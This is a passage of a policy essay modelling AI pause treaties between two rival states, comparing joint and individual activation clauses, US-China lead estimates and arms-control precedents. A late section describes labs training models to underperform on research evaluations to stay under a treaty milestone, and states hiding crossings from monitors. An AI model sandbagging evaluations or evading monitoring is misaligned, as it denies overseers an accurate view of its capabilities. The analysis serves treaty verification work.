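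A gets its lead back only if B stops when its turn comes. At month 7, A has been stopped for seven months, and B has caught up and is about to triple its pace. If B keeps going and A stays stopped until month 12, B will be 15 months of work ahead. Even if A notices and restarts the same day, it will have lost its lead by relying on B's promise to stop.

Under the joint clause, B must stop on the same day as A. If B refuses and A restarts immediately, A is still seven months ahead. If A refuses, B restarts and the race continues as though nobody had signed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements on a similar basis, using a simple model of two rival blocs to find which kind would least improve the chances of the first side to break it. By that standard the joint clause is better than individual triggers, under which a follower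 that refuses to stop has already gained seven months by waiting.

### The case for stopping only the leader

Some people who take the danger very seriously still prefer individual triggers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for them on 13 October 2023 in the comments on Greg Colbourn's forum post *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023). Hubinger put his p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, at around 80%, but he thought a global pause was basically unworkable. He wanted governments to enforce responsible scaling policies, which are if-then commitments that require a company to stop when its own model reaches a dangerous capability.

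A commenter, Akash, asked whether it would be enough to stop one company if its model could develop better AI systems and three to ten rivals were only a few months behind. Hubinger answered that the leading laboratory should have to stop and try to show that it understands its model well enough to continue. If it succeeds, it continues, still ahead, until it reaches the next barrier. If it fails, the others catch up and are "all blocked on the same spot", which shouldn't be dangerous if the barrier is in the right place.

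The two-state model gives the outcome he describes, with A and B both at 0. His design has other advantages. It lets B spend seven months on work assumed to be harmless, which the joint clause would forbid. It also gives A a strong reason to invest in safety, because the sooner A can show its system is safe, the more of its lead it keeps. If A needed only four months, B would still be three months behind when A restarted. Under a joint clause that lifts the duties for everyone once either state solves the problem, each might be tempted to leave the expensive safety work to the other.

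However, Hubinger was writing about companies under a government that could force each of them to stop at the barrier. No government can force A and B to stop, so A would have to trust B to stop at month 7. Hubinger recognised that his argument also depends on putting the barrier in the right place. If the milestone is too high, two states will end up with dangerous systems under the individual trigger, but only one will under the joint clause.

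*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives Hubinger some formal support. It models two firms that can each advance at any speed from zero to a maximum, and Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing alone, the leader slows down or pauses, the follower races until it catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. A leader can therefore give up its lead purely out of self-interest.

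The leader will wait only if it expects the follower to slow down afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader faces a rival that always races. Waiting for this rival and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured against its initial profits, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader won't wait even for a rival that would slow down.

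### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose A and B can each decide to stop or continue for the whole year, whatever the other does. The simple model then gives four values for A's lead over B at month 12.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 7 | −15 |
| A continues | 43 | 21 |

If only position mattered, A would continue in every case and would prefer an open race (21) to a joint pause (7). Any gain for one state would be a loss for the other, so they would have nothing to bargain over. But both may fear losing control of AI more than coming second, which gives them a reason to bargain. Suppose any racing, by one state or both, creates a danger that each government considers as bad as falling another *d* months behind.

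A then values a joint pause at 7 and a race at 21 − d, so it prefers the pause if d is more than 14. A gets 43 − d from continuing while B stops, so it prefers that to a joint pause if d is less than 36. B gets −7 from a joint pause and 15 − d from continuing alone, so it prefers the pause if d is more than 22.

| How bad the danger is (d) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | Prefers a race to a joint pause | Prefers a joint pause, but would gain by continuing alone |
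| 14 to 22 | Prefers a joint pause, but would gain by continuing alone | The same |
| 22 to 36 | Would still gain by continuing alone | Will stop if A stops |
| Above 36 | Will stop if B stops | Will stop if A stops |

When d is between 14 and 22, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather stop together than race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. When d is above 36, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue otherwise.

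A joint activation clause works well in an assurance game, where either state's only reason to continue is doubt that the other will comply. A common starting day with inspectors on both sides should remove most of that doubt. The clause helps much less by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would comply.

In Gan's illustrative payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does. The threat of a restart can change this. A country that discovers in time that its rival is cheating will restart, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If discovery is likely enough, and monitoring doesn't cost more than the pause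 is worth, each country's best response to a rival that complies is to comply too. Racing is still an equilibrium, so the countries also have to expect each other to stop.

### How much danger a joint pause removes

A state's choice depends on how much danger stopping would remove, and Gan's calculations suggest that a short pause by the leader alone removes almost as much as a short pause by both states. If both race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 27%, and if only the leader pauses, it falls to 29%. On these figures, the leader can get nearly all the safety benefit of a one-year joint clause by pausing alone, and the follower's participation mainly preserves the leader's lead. A longer pause is different, because after 12 months the follower overtakes a leader that has paused alone. A two-year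 joint pause would reduce the risk to 7%.

These percentages come from a scenario in which full-speed development by a single country already carries a 75% risk. They also assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country safely reaches the final level of capability. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous until it reaches that level itself, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the winner does about the loser's AI.

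Restraint by one competitor seems to have much less effect among companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equally capable laboratories racing for a commercial prize. In the model, they take 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. The accord would not slow the race in Gan's model, because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster.

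### How bad the danger has to look

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a state must consider a catastrophe before a moratorium on superintelligence is in its own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a moderate part, their formulas give three ranges.

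| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.8 | Only racing, although both would prefer a joint pause |
| About 0.8 to 2.2 | Either a joint pause or a joint race |
| Above about 2.2 | Only a joint pause |

The lowest range is a prisoner's dilemma, and the middle range is an assurance game. Anyone who thinks that losing control of superintelligence could kill everybody would presumably put C far above 2.2, and so would want to pause even if the rival raced. In that case, the states might not need a clause. The clause matters most to governments that consider a catastrophe roughly as bad as victory is good.

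The results change when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both behave alike, then for values of C between about 0.7 and 1.6 the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". In the simple model of A and B, however, A is harder to satisfy than B. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues give both states the same boost from racing, which is worth little to a state that will probably win anyway. In the simple model, A works three times as fast as B at first, so it has much more to gain from each extra month. Drafters therefore can't assume that the leader will be the one to resist.

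Fudenberg and Koh also find a middle range in which racing and restraint are both stable. They summarise the risk from racing in one number, the effective hazard λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety knowledge advances at speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria when

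(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α

Below this range, restraint can't last, and above it, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the range runs from 0.5 to 1. Its width is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm suffers from its rival's progress, the more often the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, which favours restraint.

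The firms can sustain restraint in this model if each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race forever once either departs from it. While the risk stays below the upper limit, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The threat resembles a joint clause that lets each state leave as soon as the other breaks it, but it works less well if a firm can hide its progress for a while.

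### Signing before anyone knows who will be first

Agreement should be easiest while A and B each think they have an even chance of crossing first. Without a treaty, each expects to end the year either 21 months ahead or 21 months behind. With a joint clause, each expects to end it 7 months ahead or behind. The average is zero in both cases, so a government that weighs gains and losses equally loses nothing on average by signing. If the treaty would reduce even a small danger, that is reason enough to sign.

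Once A knows it will be first, it expects to lose 14 months of its 21-month gap under the joint clause and all 21 under an individual trigger. It will sign only if it thinks the danger is worse than that loss. B, knowing it will be second, would prefer the individual trigger because it lets B catch up. The two governments might have accepted the same draft a year earlier, but now they disagree about who should bear the loss. Before anyone knows the order, the individual trigger has a slight advantage because it leaves nobody behind, but it still relies on the follower to stop at month 7.

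In reality, both governments have a fair idea of who is ahead, although they may be less sure who will reach a research automation milestone first. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that greater uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they haven't modelled this. Their conjecture follows an older result in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

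In that model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of safety. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of

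μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that is more than 1. For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Maximum enmity (e = 1) | Half that enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Having more teams also raises the risk. Five teams with maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities would have a 70% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust to reduce enmity and merging projects to reduce the number of teams.

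Their assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes it for a race between two states by letting luck play a part and varying how decisive a small advantage is. Publishing both states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close sacrifice safety to win. Public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider it unrealistic that a state wouldn't know its own capability.

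Under a joint activation clause, A and B's first reports will show how far apart they are, which is another reason to settle the milestone and the duties in advance. If small advantages turn out to decide the AI race, those reports could also make the months before a state crosses the milestone more dangerous, since nothing restrains either state until then.

A shared trigger reduces what a state can gain by getting ahead before the crossing. In the simple model, without a treaty, an extra month of lead before the crossing grows to three months of work by the end of the year. The lead stays at one month under a shared trigger and disappears under an individual trigger. Both triggers therefore weaken the incentive to sprint for the milestone, but the individual trigger weakens it more.

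### A follower that stays behind

The joint clause keeps B in second place, which could make B more dangerous when it restarts. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states whose knowledge of a risky technology grows partly by chance. Each can use the technology now or wait to understand the risks better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower waits unless it catches up, so the shared risk is lower while it stays behind. But if they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it takes more risks in the hope of winning and may provoke the leader into doing the same. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

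*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The result fits the theory, although the players were not governments and nobody's survival was at stake.

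After a year under the joint clause, B would restart seven months behind a rival that works three times as fast, whereas an individual trigger would have let B catch up. If the two governments are still hostile, B will be strongly tempted to skimp on safety. The terms for lifting the duties could reduce that temptation by letting B reach the milestone before A goes any further, but A would then give up the lead that persuaded it to sign.

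## What a large lead does to the bargain

In the simple model, A leads by seven months because the United States appears to be about that far ahead of China. If A led by two years, A would give up more under the same clause, and the clause would stop B while B's AI was still far from the milestone.

### How far ahead the United States is

Finke takes the seven months from Emberson's comparison for Epoch AI. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch's capability index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the leading American models.

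In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or programming what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of a lead that earlier estimates had put at six to twelve months, but one kind of coding is thin evidence for that. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, gives a better comparison. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the British government's testers at AISI found that it attacked three simulated computer networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, which is a gap of about four months on that kind of task.

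Small differences in test scores can correspond to several months of work. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026), but a test can show only a few percent of difference between two models that both score near the top. Epoch AI has calculated the gap in both points and months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include some of the strongest Chinese ones. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, which is roughly 5% of a leading model's score and equivalent to four months.

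All of these comparisons use released models. A milestone would apply to whatever A's laboratories run internally, so the lead that matters for the clause could be longer.

They also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, not how long China would need to reach today's American level by itself. The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms Americans discovered and from *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese developers would soon have nothing newer to learn from. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly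 sophisticated distillation methods.

The raw lead is how far behind a joint clause would leave China, and the catch-up time is how long the United States could pause alone before losing its place. Both may soon grow because of a chip rule that the US Commerce Department introduced on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide more have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, wants to stop companies from getting round existing export limits by renting chips abroad.

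Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. One company's release schedule is a weak guide to a country's progress, but if China's pace did halve while America's stayed the same, a seven-month American lead would grow to 13 months after one year and to two years after 34 months.

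A crossing could produce a two-year lead much sooner. In the simple model, a state's research runs three times as fast after it crosses, so if A crosses eight months before B, it will have done 24 months' worth of work by the time B crosses.

### The simple model with a two-year lead

Suppose A reaches the milestone, at position 0, when B is at −24. Without a treaty, A works at triple pace for a year and ends at 36. B, still short of the milestone, works at its ordinary pace and ends at −12, so the gap is 48. Under an individual trigger, only A stops and B moves up to −12, so the gap is 12. Under a joint clause, both stop and the gap stays at 24.

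| Months of work | 7-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A's gap over B after a year with no treaty | 21 | 48 |
| A's gap with an individual trigger | 0 | 12 |
| A's gap with a joint clause | 7 | 24 |
| What the joint clause costs A, compared with no treaty | 14 | 24 |
| What the individual trigger costs A, compared with no treaty | 21 | 36 |

The advantage A loses in a joint pause grows with its lead only until the lead is as long as the pause. If A works k times as fast after crossing, a pause of T months loses it (k − 1) × L months of advantage when its lead of L months is shorter than the pause, and (k − 1) × T months when the lead is longer. With k = 3, A loses 24 months of advantage in a one-year pause whether it leads by one year or five, and it would lose more in a longer pause if its lead were more than a year.

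With a seven-month lead, A prefers a joint pause to a race if it considers the danger as bad as falling more than 14 months further behind. With a two-year lead, the threshold rises to 24 months. A government that far ahead will probably refuse to sign if it mainly wants to win, but it may still sign if it fears the technology itself.

Even if A fears the technology, it may not want a treaty, because with a two-year lead it could pause alone for a year and still be a year ahead. The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to argue that the United States should slow its own companies even if China won't join, since it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A needs B's signature only for a pause longer than B would take to catch up. B therefore has little to offer if the danger takes six months of research to fix, but a two-year lead doesn't change much if the fix takes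 a decade.

A's lead may also be less secure than it looks. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman AI right after they built it. A two-year lead is worth much less to A if a single theft can end it. A therefore gives up less by signing, and B can bargain by offering inspections that would make stolen models hard to use.

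B gains more from the treaty than it did when it started seven months behind, because it ends the year 24 months behind instead of 48. It also has less to gain by cheating, because it is too far back to cross the milestone within a year. Carrying on alone would gain it only 12 months, compared with 22 in the earlier case. In theory, B should now be the easier government to persuade.

That result again depends on AI greatly speeding up A's research. It also assumes that B's research is as dangerous as A's, which B may well doubt. A laboratory in B that moves from 24 months short of the milestone to 12 months short is repeating what A did safely a year or two earlier. B's officials would have trouble explaining to their laboratories why the work had to stop, and might see little harm in letting it continue.

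Finke expects the size of the lead to affect the terms for lifting the limits as well. A leader that has a large lead and worries mainly about risk can insist on a condition that tracks the danger closely, even if it is hard to verify. B, two years behind, would then have to wait for a judgement it couldn't check.

### Timing the crossing and using the system

A can largely choose when the clause activates. Until B gets close to the milestone, only A can cross it, and A's laboratories could stay just below the threshold while they build up stocks of chips and training data, sign up customers and improve their security. A could wait at most the length of its lead, whether seven months or two years, before B crossed the milestone and activated the clause itself.

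A could also hurry to cross the milestone so that the treaty's duties began when B was weakest. For example, if Chinese companies lost much of their overseas computing power in February 2027 and an American laboratory crossed the milestone that spring, the duties would stop the Chinese companies before they had found a replacement. The timing might be a coincidence, but China would be unlikely to believe that.

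Drafters could limit A's control by adding a latest date, so that the duties begin at the first crossing or on, say, 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. They would still have to guess how fast AI will improve, but a bad guess would do less damage than in a treaty with only a fixed date. If the date were too early, the duties would burden every party long before anyone had built anything dangerous.

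After activation, A still has the system that crossed the milestone. Even if the treaty forbids A to use it for AI research, A could use it to design weapons, break into computer networks or run factories, and B would face that risk for the whole pause. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a seven-month lead means A's system can complete tasks about four times as long as B's can, and a two-year lead means tasks about a hundred times as long.

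A full pause that lets companies serve customers but not train new models would also give A's companies a commercial advantage, because they could sell the best AI in the world for a year with no prospect of a competitor. The parties could remove most of B's worry by requiring A to store the new system and go back to an older one. But A would then give up the product its companies had just spent heavily on, and the larger the lead, the more it would give up.

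The clause has a different problem if A has already crossed the milestone when the treaty takes effect. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to an act or event that was over before the treaty entered into force, unless the parties intended otherwise. If the clause activates "when a party crosses the milestone", A could argue that its earlier crossing doesn't count, and B might then be the only state that could still trigger the clause. The simplest solution is to define the trigger as having a system that meets the milestone, since that situation continues after the treaty takes effect.

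Such wording would turn the clause into an immediate pause. A could no longer sign in the hope that the event would never happen, and its government would have to accept the full sacrifice on the first day. What A must give up also grows during the negotiations. If the two states started as near-equals, with A seven months ahead, and the treaty took effect six months after A's crossing, A would be at 18 and B at −1, so the pause would leave B 19 months behind.

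The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI can fully automate coding, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. The parties could reduce this risk by testing each other's best systems before signing and attaching the results to the treaty. They would then know how capable each party's systems were, though the results might weaken A's negotiating position, and B might discover that it was further behind than it had thought.

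### Two offers on multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1970 over missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States had been flight-testing them since August 1968 and was about to deploy the first. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one.

When the strategic arms talks resumed in Vienna in April 1970, the American side offered to ban the testing and deployment of these missiles, but not their production, with on-site inspections. The United States could therefore have built and stockpiled a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could never have tested its own. The Soviet side proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspectors. Under that plan, the Americans could not have built their missiles while Soviet engineers caught up.

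These offers closely resemble the two designs open to A and B, and each government proposed the version that suited its position. The American offer, like a joint clause, would have stopped both countries where they were, and the Soviet offer would have let the follower catch up, as an individual trigger does.

They didn't agree. The first American missiles with multiple warheads entered service that June, and the arms agreement the two countries signed in 1972 did not limit such warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s many American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American position, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where these weapons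 would lead.

The leader therefore kept its advantage for about five years and then faced the same weapon. This gives A a reason to value a joint pause even when it is far ahead, provided B can eventually catch up. But the unequal positions may not have been the main cause of the failure. The American armed forces wanted the weapon, and the American offer included inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always rejected. Perhaps neither government wanted a ban enough to accept any version of it.

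An earlier trigger might have helped, because a country needs a series of test flights before it can rely on a new missile. If the two governments had agreed by mid-1968 that the first test by either would end testing for both, the United States would have had only an unproven design, and its lead would have been worth much less. For AI, this supports setting the milestone below the level at which the leader's system becomes decisively useful.

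### The dividing line in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, shows that governments can accept a lasting inequality. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other state that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of its nuclear materials.

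Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received two main promises in return. They would have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties would negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Almost every state has joined the treaty.

Inspectors could check whether a state without nuclear weapons was keeping its promise, but the five nuclear states' promise to negotiate on disarmament had no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that this promise obliges states to conclude the negotiations, yet all five still have nuclear weapons. If B accepts a permanent position behind A in exchange for future benefits, it should expect the same difficulty in getting them unless the treaty fixes their amounts and dates.

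The treaty's success is also weaker evidence for A and B than it appears. Most of the states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons were not close to building one. Many had American or Soviet protection, and all of them benefited when their neighbours made the same promise. The treaty let both great rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons and some prospect of building them, and they never joined. India objected that the treaty discriminated between states, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

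In AI, B is China, the second most capable state. If the leader is far ahead, a joint clause would bind China while it was still well short of the milestone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that dozens of states without frontier laboratories might accept such a position, but it gives little reason to think that China would.

### Making an unequal pause acceptable

Most changes that would make the pause fairer to B take months of advantage away from A, which already has the most to lose. The simple model gives the number of months for several of these changes.

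| Change to the joint clause | Gap after a year, 7-month lead | Gap after a year, 24-month lead | Who loses by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 24 | |
| B may continue up to the milestone | 0 | 12 | A |
| B may continue at half pace | 1 | 18 | A |
| The duties lapse after six months | 19 | 36 | B |
| B stops and A continues | 43 | 60 | B |

Letting B continue up to the milestone leaves the two states in the same relative positions as an individual trigger would, but it can be safer for A. Because the clause has already activated for both states, inspectors would enter B's laboratories on the day A stops, and A would not have to rely only on B's promise to stop months later. The parties could also set B's limit slightly below the milestone. If the limit were three months short of it and B started seven months behind, B could work for four more months, and only A would have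 a system that had crossed. This remedy would put the whole world at some risk, because B would end up close enough to the milestone to cross it quickly if the agreement broke down.

If A has a two-year lead, it loses half of it in the first year and the rest in the second. A may accept this more easily than a government with a short lead would, because it stays ahead for two years and can watch how B behaves during that time. A would still need a way to stop B at the limit.

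Graduated duties transfer less from A to B. The parties could let B work at half pace, for example by capping the computing power it uses for research. Similarly, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer gave developing countries that used little of them ten more years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help them. The extra time had no military value, though, so the richer countries gave up much less than A would.

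The duties could instead depend on what the other side does. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could start with a limit on risk that it is willing to meet alone, then tighten the limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China accelerates. A state with a large lead can take the first step without giving up much of that lead. If A stopped alone for three months, a B that was 24 months behind would still be 21 months behind, and A would have learned whether B was willing to respond. Only A loses time in this test, and if its lead were four months, it probably couldn't risk losing three.

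A could also keep its lead and share what the AI produces. It might give B's hospitals new medicines, pay B part of the income from the system, or let B's companies rent it. Sharing money or medicines would cost A's companies or taxpayers something but wouldn't reduce A's research advantage. Renting out the system is riskier because B could distil it, which OpenAI and Anthropic have been working to prevent. Sharing the research itself would close the gap fastest, but A would lose its advantage. Even the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A relies on such openness, finds it less desirable for the United States alone to publish all its research.

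A could also offer computing power. The American chip rule requires licences, so Washington could grant more of them if China agreed to a joint clause. Chinese companies could use the extra power to serve customers during the pause. The risk for A is that B would restart with more chips if the treaty collapsed. Nuclear exporters ran into a similar problem in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export controls, and some states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty complained that they were not getting the technology it had promised them.

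When A has a large lead, short renewable terms usually favor A. B could refuse to renew a pause that kept it behind, but A's threat to refuse is stronger. If the duties lapsed after six months, A would return to triple pace, and by the end of the year B would be 36 months behind instead of 24. A could therefore demand something at each renewal, and B would usually have to agree. Short terms help B mainly when the lead is small or when A fears the technology enough to make concessions for every extension.

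The Non-Proliferation Treaty had one such renewal. It was to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the 1995 conference, the states without nuclear weapons could have asked for another limited term, but they agreed to an indefinite extension alongside political commitments that included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the test-ban treaty that year, but it has never entered into force, and the states without nuclear weapons have had no comparable leverage since. If B accepts short terms, it should keep them short until A has delivered what it promised.

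OpenAI has offered a much more one-sided remedy. Its 2018 Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical condition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the promise, which was still in the Charter at the time, as evidence that OpenAI itself feared a race without time for safety.

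Like a joint activation clause, the promise changes one developer's duties when another makes progress, but it binds only the follower. If A started 24 months of work ahead and continued at triple pace while B stopped, A would be 60 months ahead after a year. The follower makes almost all the concessions, in exchange for an end to the race and perhaps some influence over what the leader builds. The follower also judges whether the leader is safety-conscious, so a company that didn't want to stop could easily decide that the leader wasn't.

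Two companies in the same country might accept this, because a court could enforce their contract and shareholders could be compensated with a stake in the winner. Felstead points out that they would still have to worry about antitrust law. If B stopped to help A, it would be trusting a rival state with a technology that could decide the balance of power between them. B would want at least a share of control over the system, and A would give up part of its lead by agreeing.

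## Hiding progress before and after activation

Evaluators can misjudge a model, but governments can also deceive each other. A state might hide a crossing, keep its test results just under the milestone, falsely declare a crossing, or secretly continue forbidden work after activation. Who gains from each deception depends on the kind of trigger.

| Act | Who gains under an individual trigger | Who gains under a joint clause |
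|---|---|---|
| Hiding a crossing | The leader, and later the follower | The leader, until the follower crosses |
| Keeping test results under the milestone | The same states, at less risk of punishment | The leader, at less risk of punishment |
| Falsely declaring a crossing | Nobody, except by accusing a rival | A state that is losing ground |
| Covert continuation | Each state, after its own crossing | Both states, from the day of activation |

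If A hides its crossing under an individual trigger, it keeps working at triple pace, while an honest B stops when it reaches the milestone. Under a joint clause, A's silence also leaves B free to work until B declares its own crossing seven months later, which binds them both. B has reason to expose A under either design, but doing so under the joint clause would also stop B's laboratories. If B's government doubts that AI is speeding up A's research, it has little to gain from a pause and may prefer not to investigate closely.

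A laboratory can keep its results under the milestone by training a model to do badly on research tasks, or by withholding the tools and prompts it needs to perform at its best. Evaluators sometimes miss things, so A can then blame them. If the only consequence is that the clause activates late, A gains even when the deception is discovered. Suppose the joint body discovers it after three months, when A is at 9 and B is at −4. Under a joint clause, they stop 13 months apart instead of seven. Under an individual trigger, A stops at 9 and B at 0, whereas they would have ended level if A had been honest.

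The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this kind of deliberate underperformance. They could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should restore any ability the laboratory had suppressed. They could also have AI auditors review all of the laboratory's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail, but those auditors would need to see nearly everything the laboratory does.

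False declarations are mainly a problem for the joint clause, because a state that falsely announces its own crossing then stops its rival as well as itself. If A and B work at the same pace before the milestone, B gains nothing by this, since it is seven months behind whenever they stop. B does have a reason to declare falsely if it suspects that A has secretly crossed, because stopping both states would hold the gap at seven months instead of letting it grow to 21. It also has a reason if a chip shortage has halved its pace, because it then falls another month behind for every two months that both keep working.

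If B exaggerates its own progress, the joint body can expose the lie fairly easily by asking to test the system, because B can't show evaluators an AI researcher it hasn't built. A false accusation against A is harder to dismiss, because the evidence is in A's laboratory and A may have legitimate reasons to keep people out.

### What it takes to make the leader declare

How good does the monitoring have to be? Suppose that each state cares only about its position at month 12, that the other state is honest, and that a cheat who gets caught ends the year 14 months behind. If honesty would leave the cheat H months ahead, successful cheating would leave it G months ahead, and discovery would leave it F months behind, cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches

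(G − H) / (G + F)

Under an individual trigger, if A is honest, it ends the year level with B, so H is 0. If A hides its crossing all year, it reaches 36 while B stops at 0, so G is 36. With F at 14, A does better by hiding unless the chance of detection is at least 36/50, or 72%.

Under a joint clause, A ends the year seven months ahead if it is honest. If it hides, it works at triple pace for seven months and reaches 21. B then arrives at 0 and declares, which activates the clause for both. The calculation assumes that A obeys from then on, so A ends 21 months ahead. The required chance of detection is (21 − 7)/(21 + 14) = 14/35, or 40%.

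The joint clause needs much less detection for two reasons. First, by declaring at once, A stops B and secures its seven-month lead, whereas under an individual trigger declaring gains A nothing. Second, B's own crossing cuts A's hiding short at month 7.

The shorter hiding period also gives inspectors less time, which offsets some of the advantage. A 72% chance over twelve months equals about 10% a month, and a 40% chance over seven months equals about 7% a month. The difference is still useful, but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

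A might also disobey the clause after B's crossing activates it. If A continues in secret until month 12, it ends 36 months ahead of B, and the required chance of detection rises to 29/50, or 58%.

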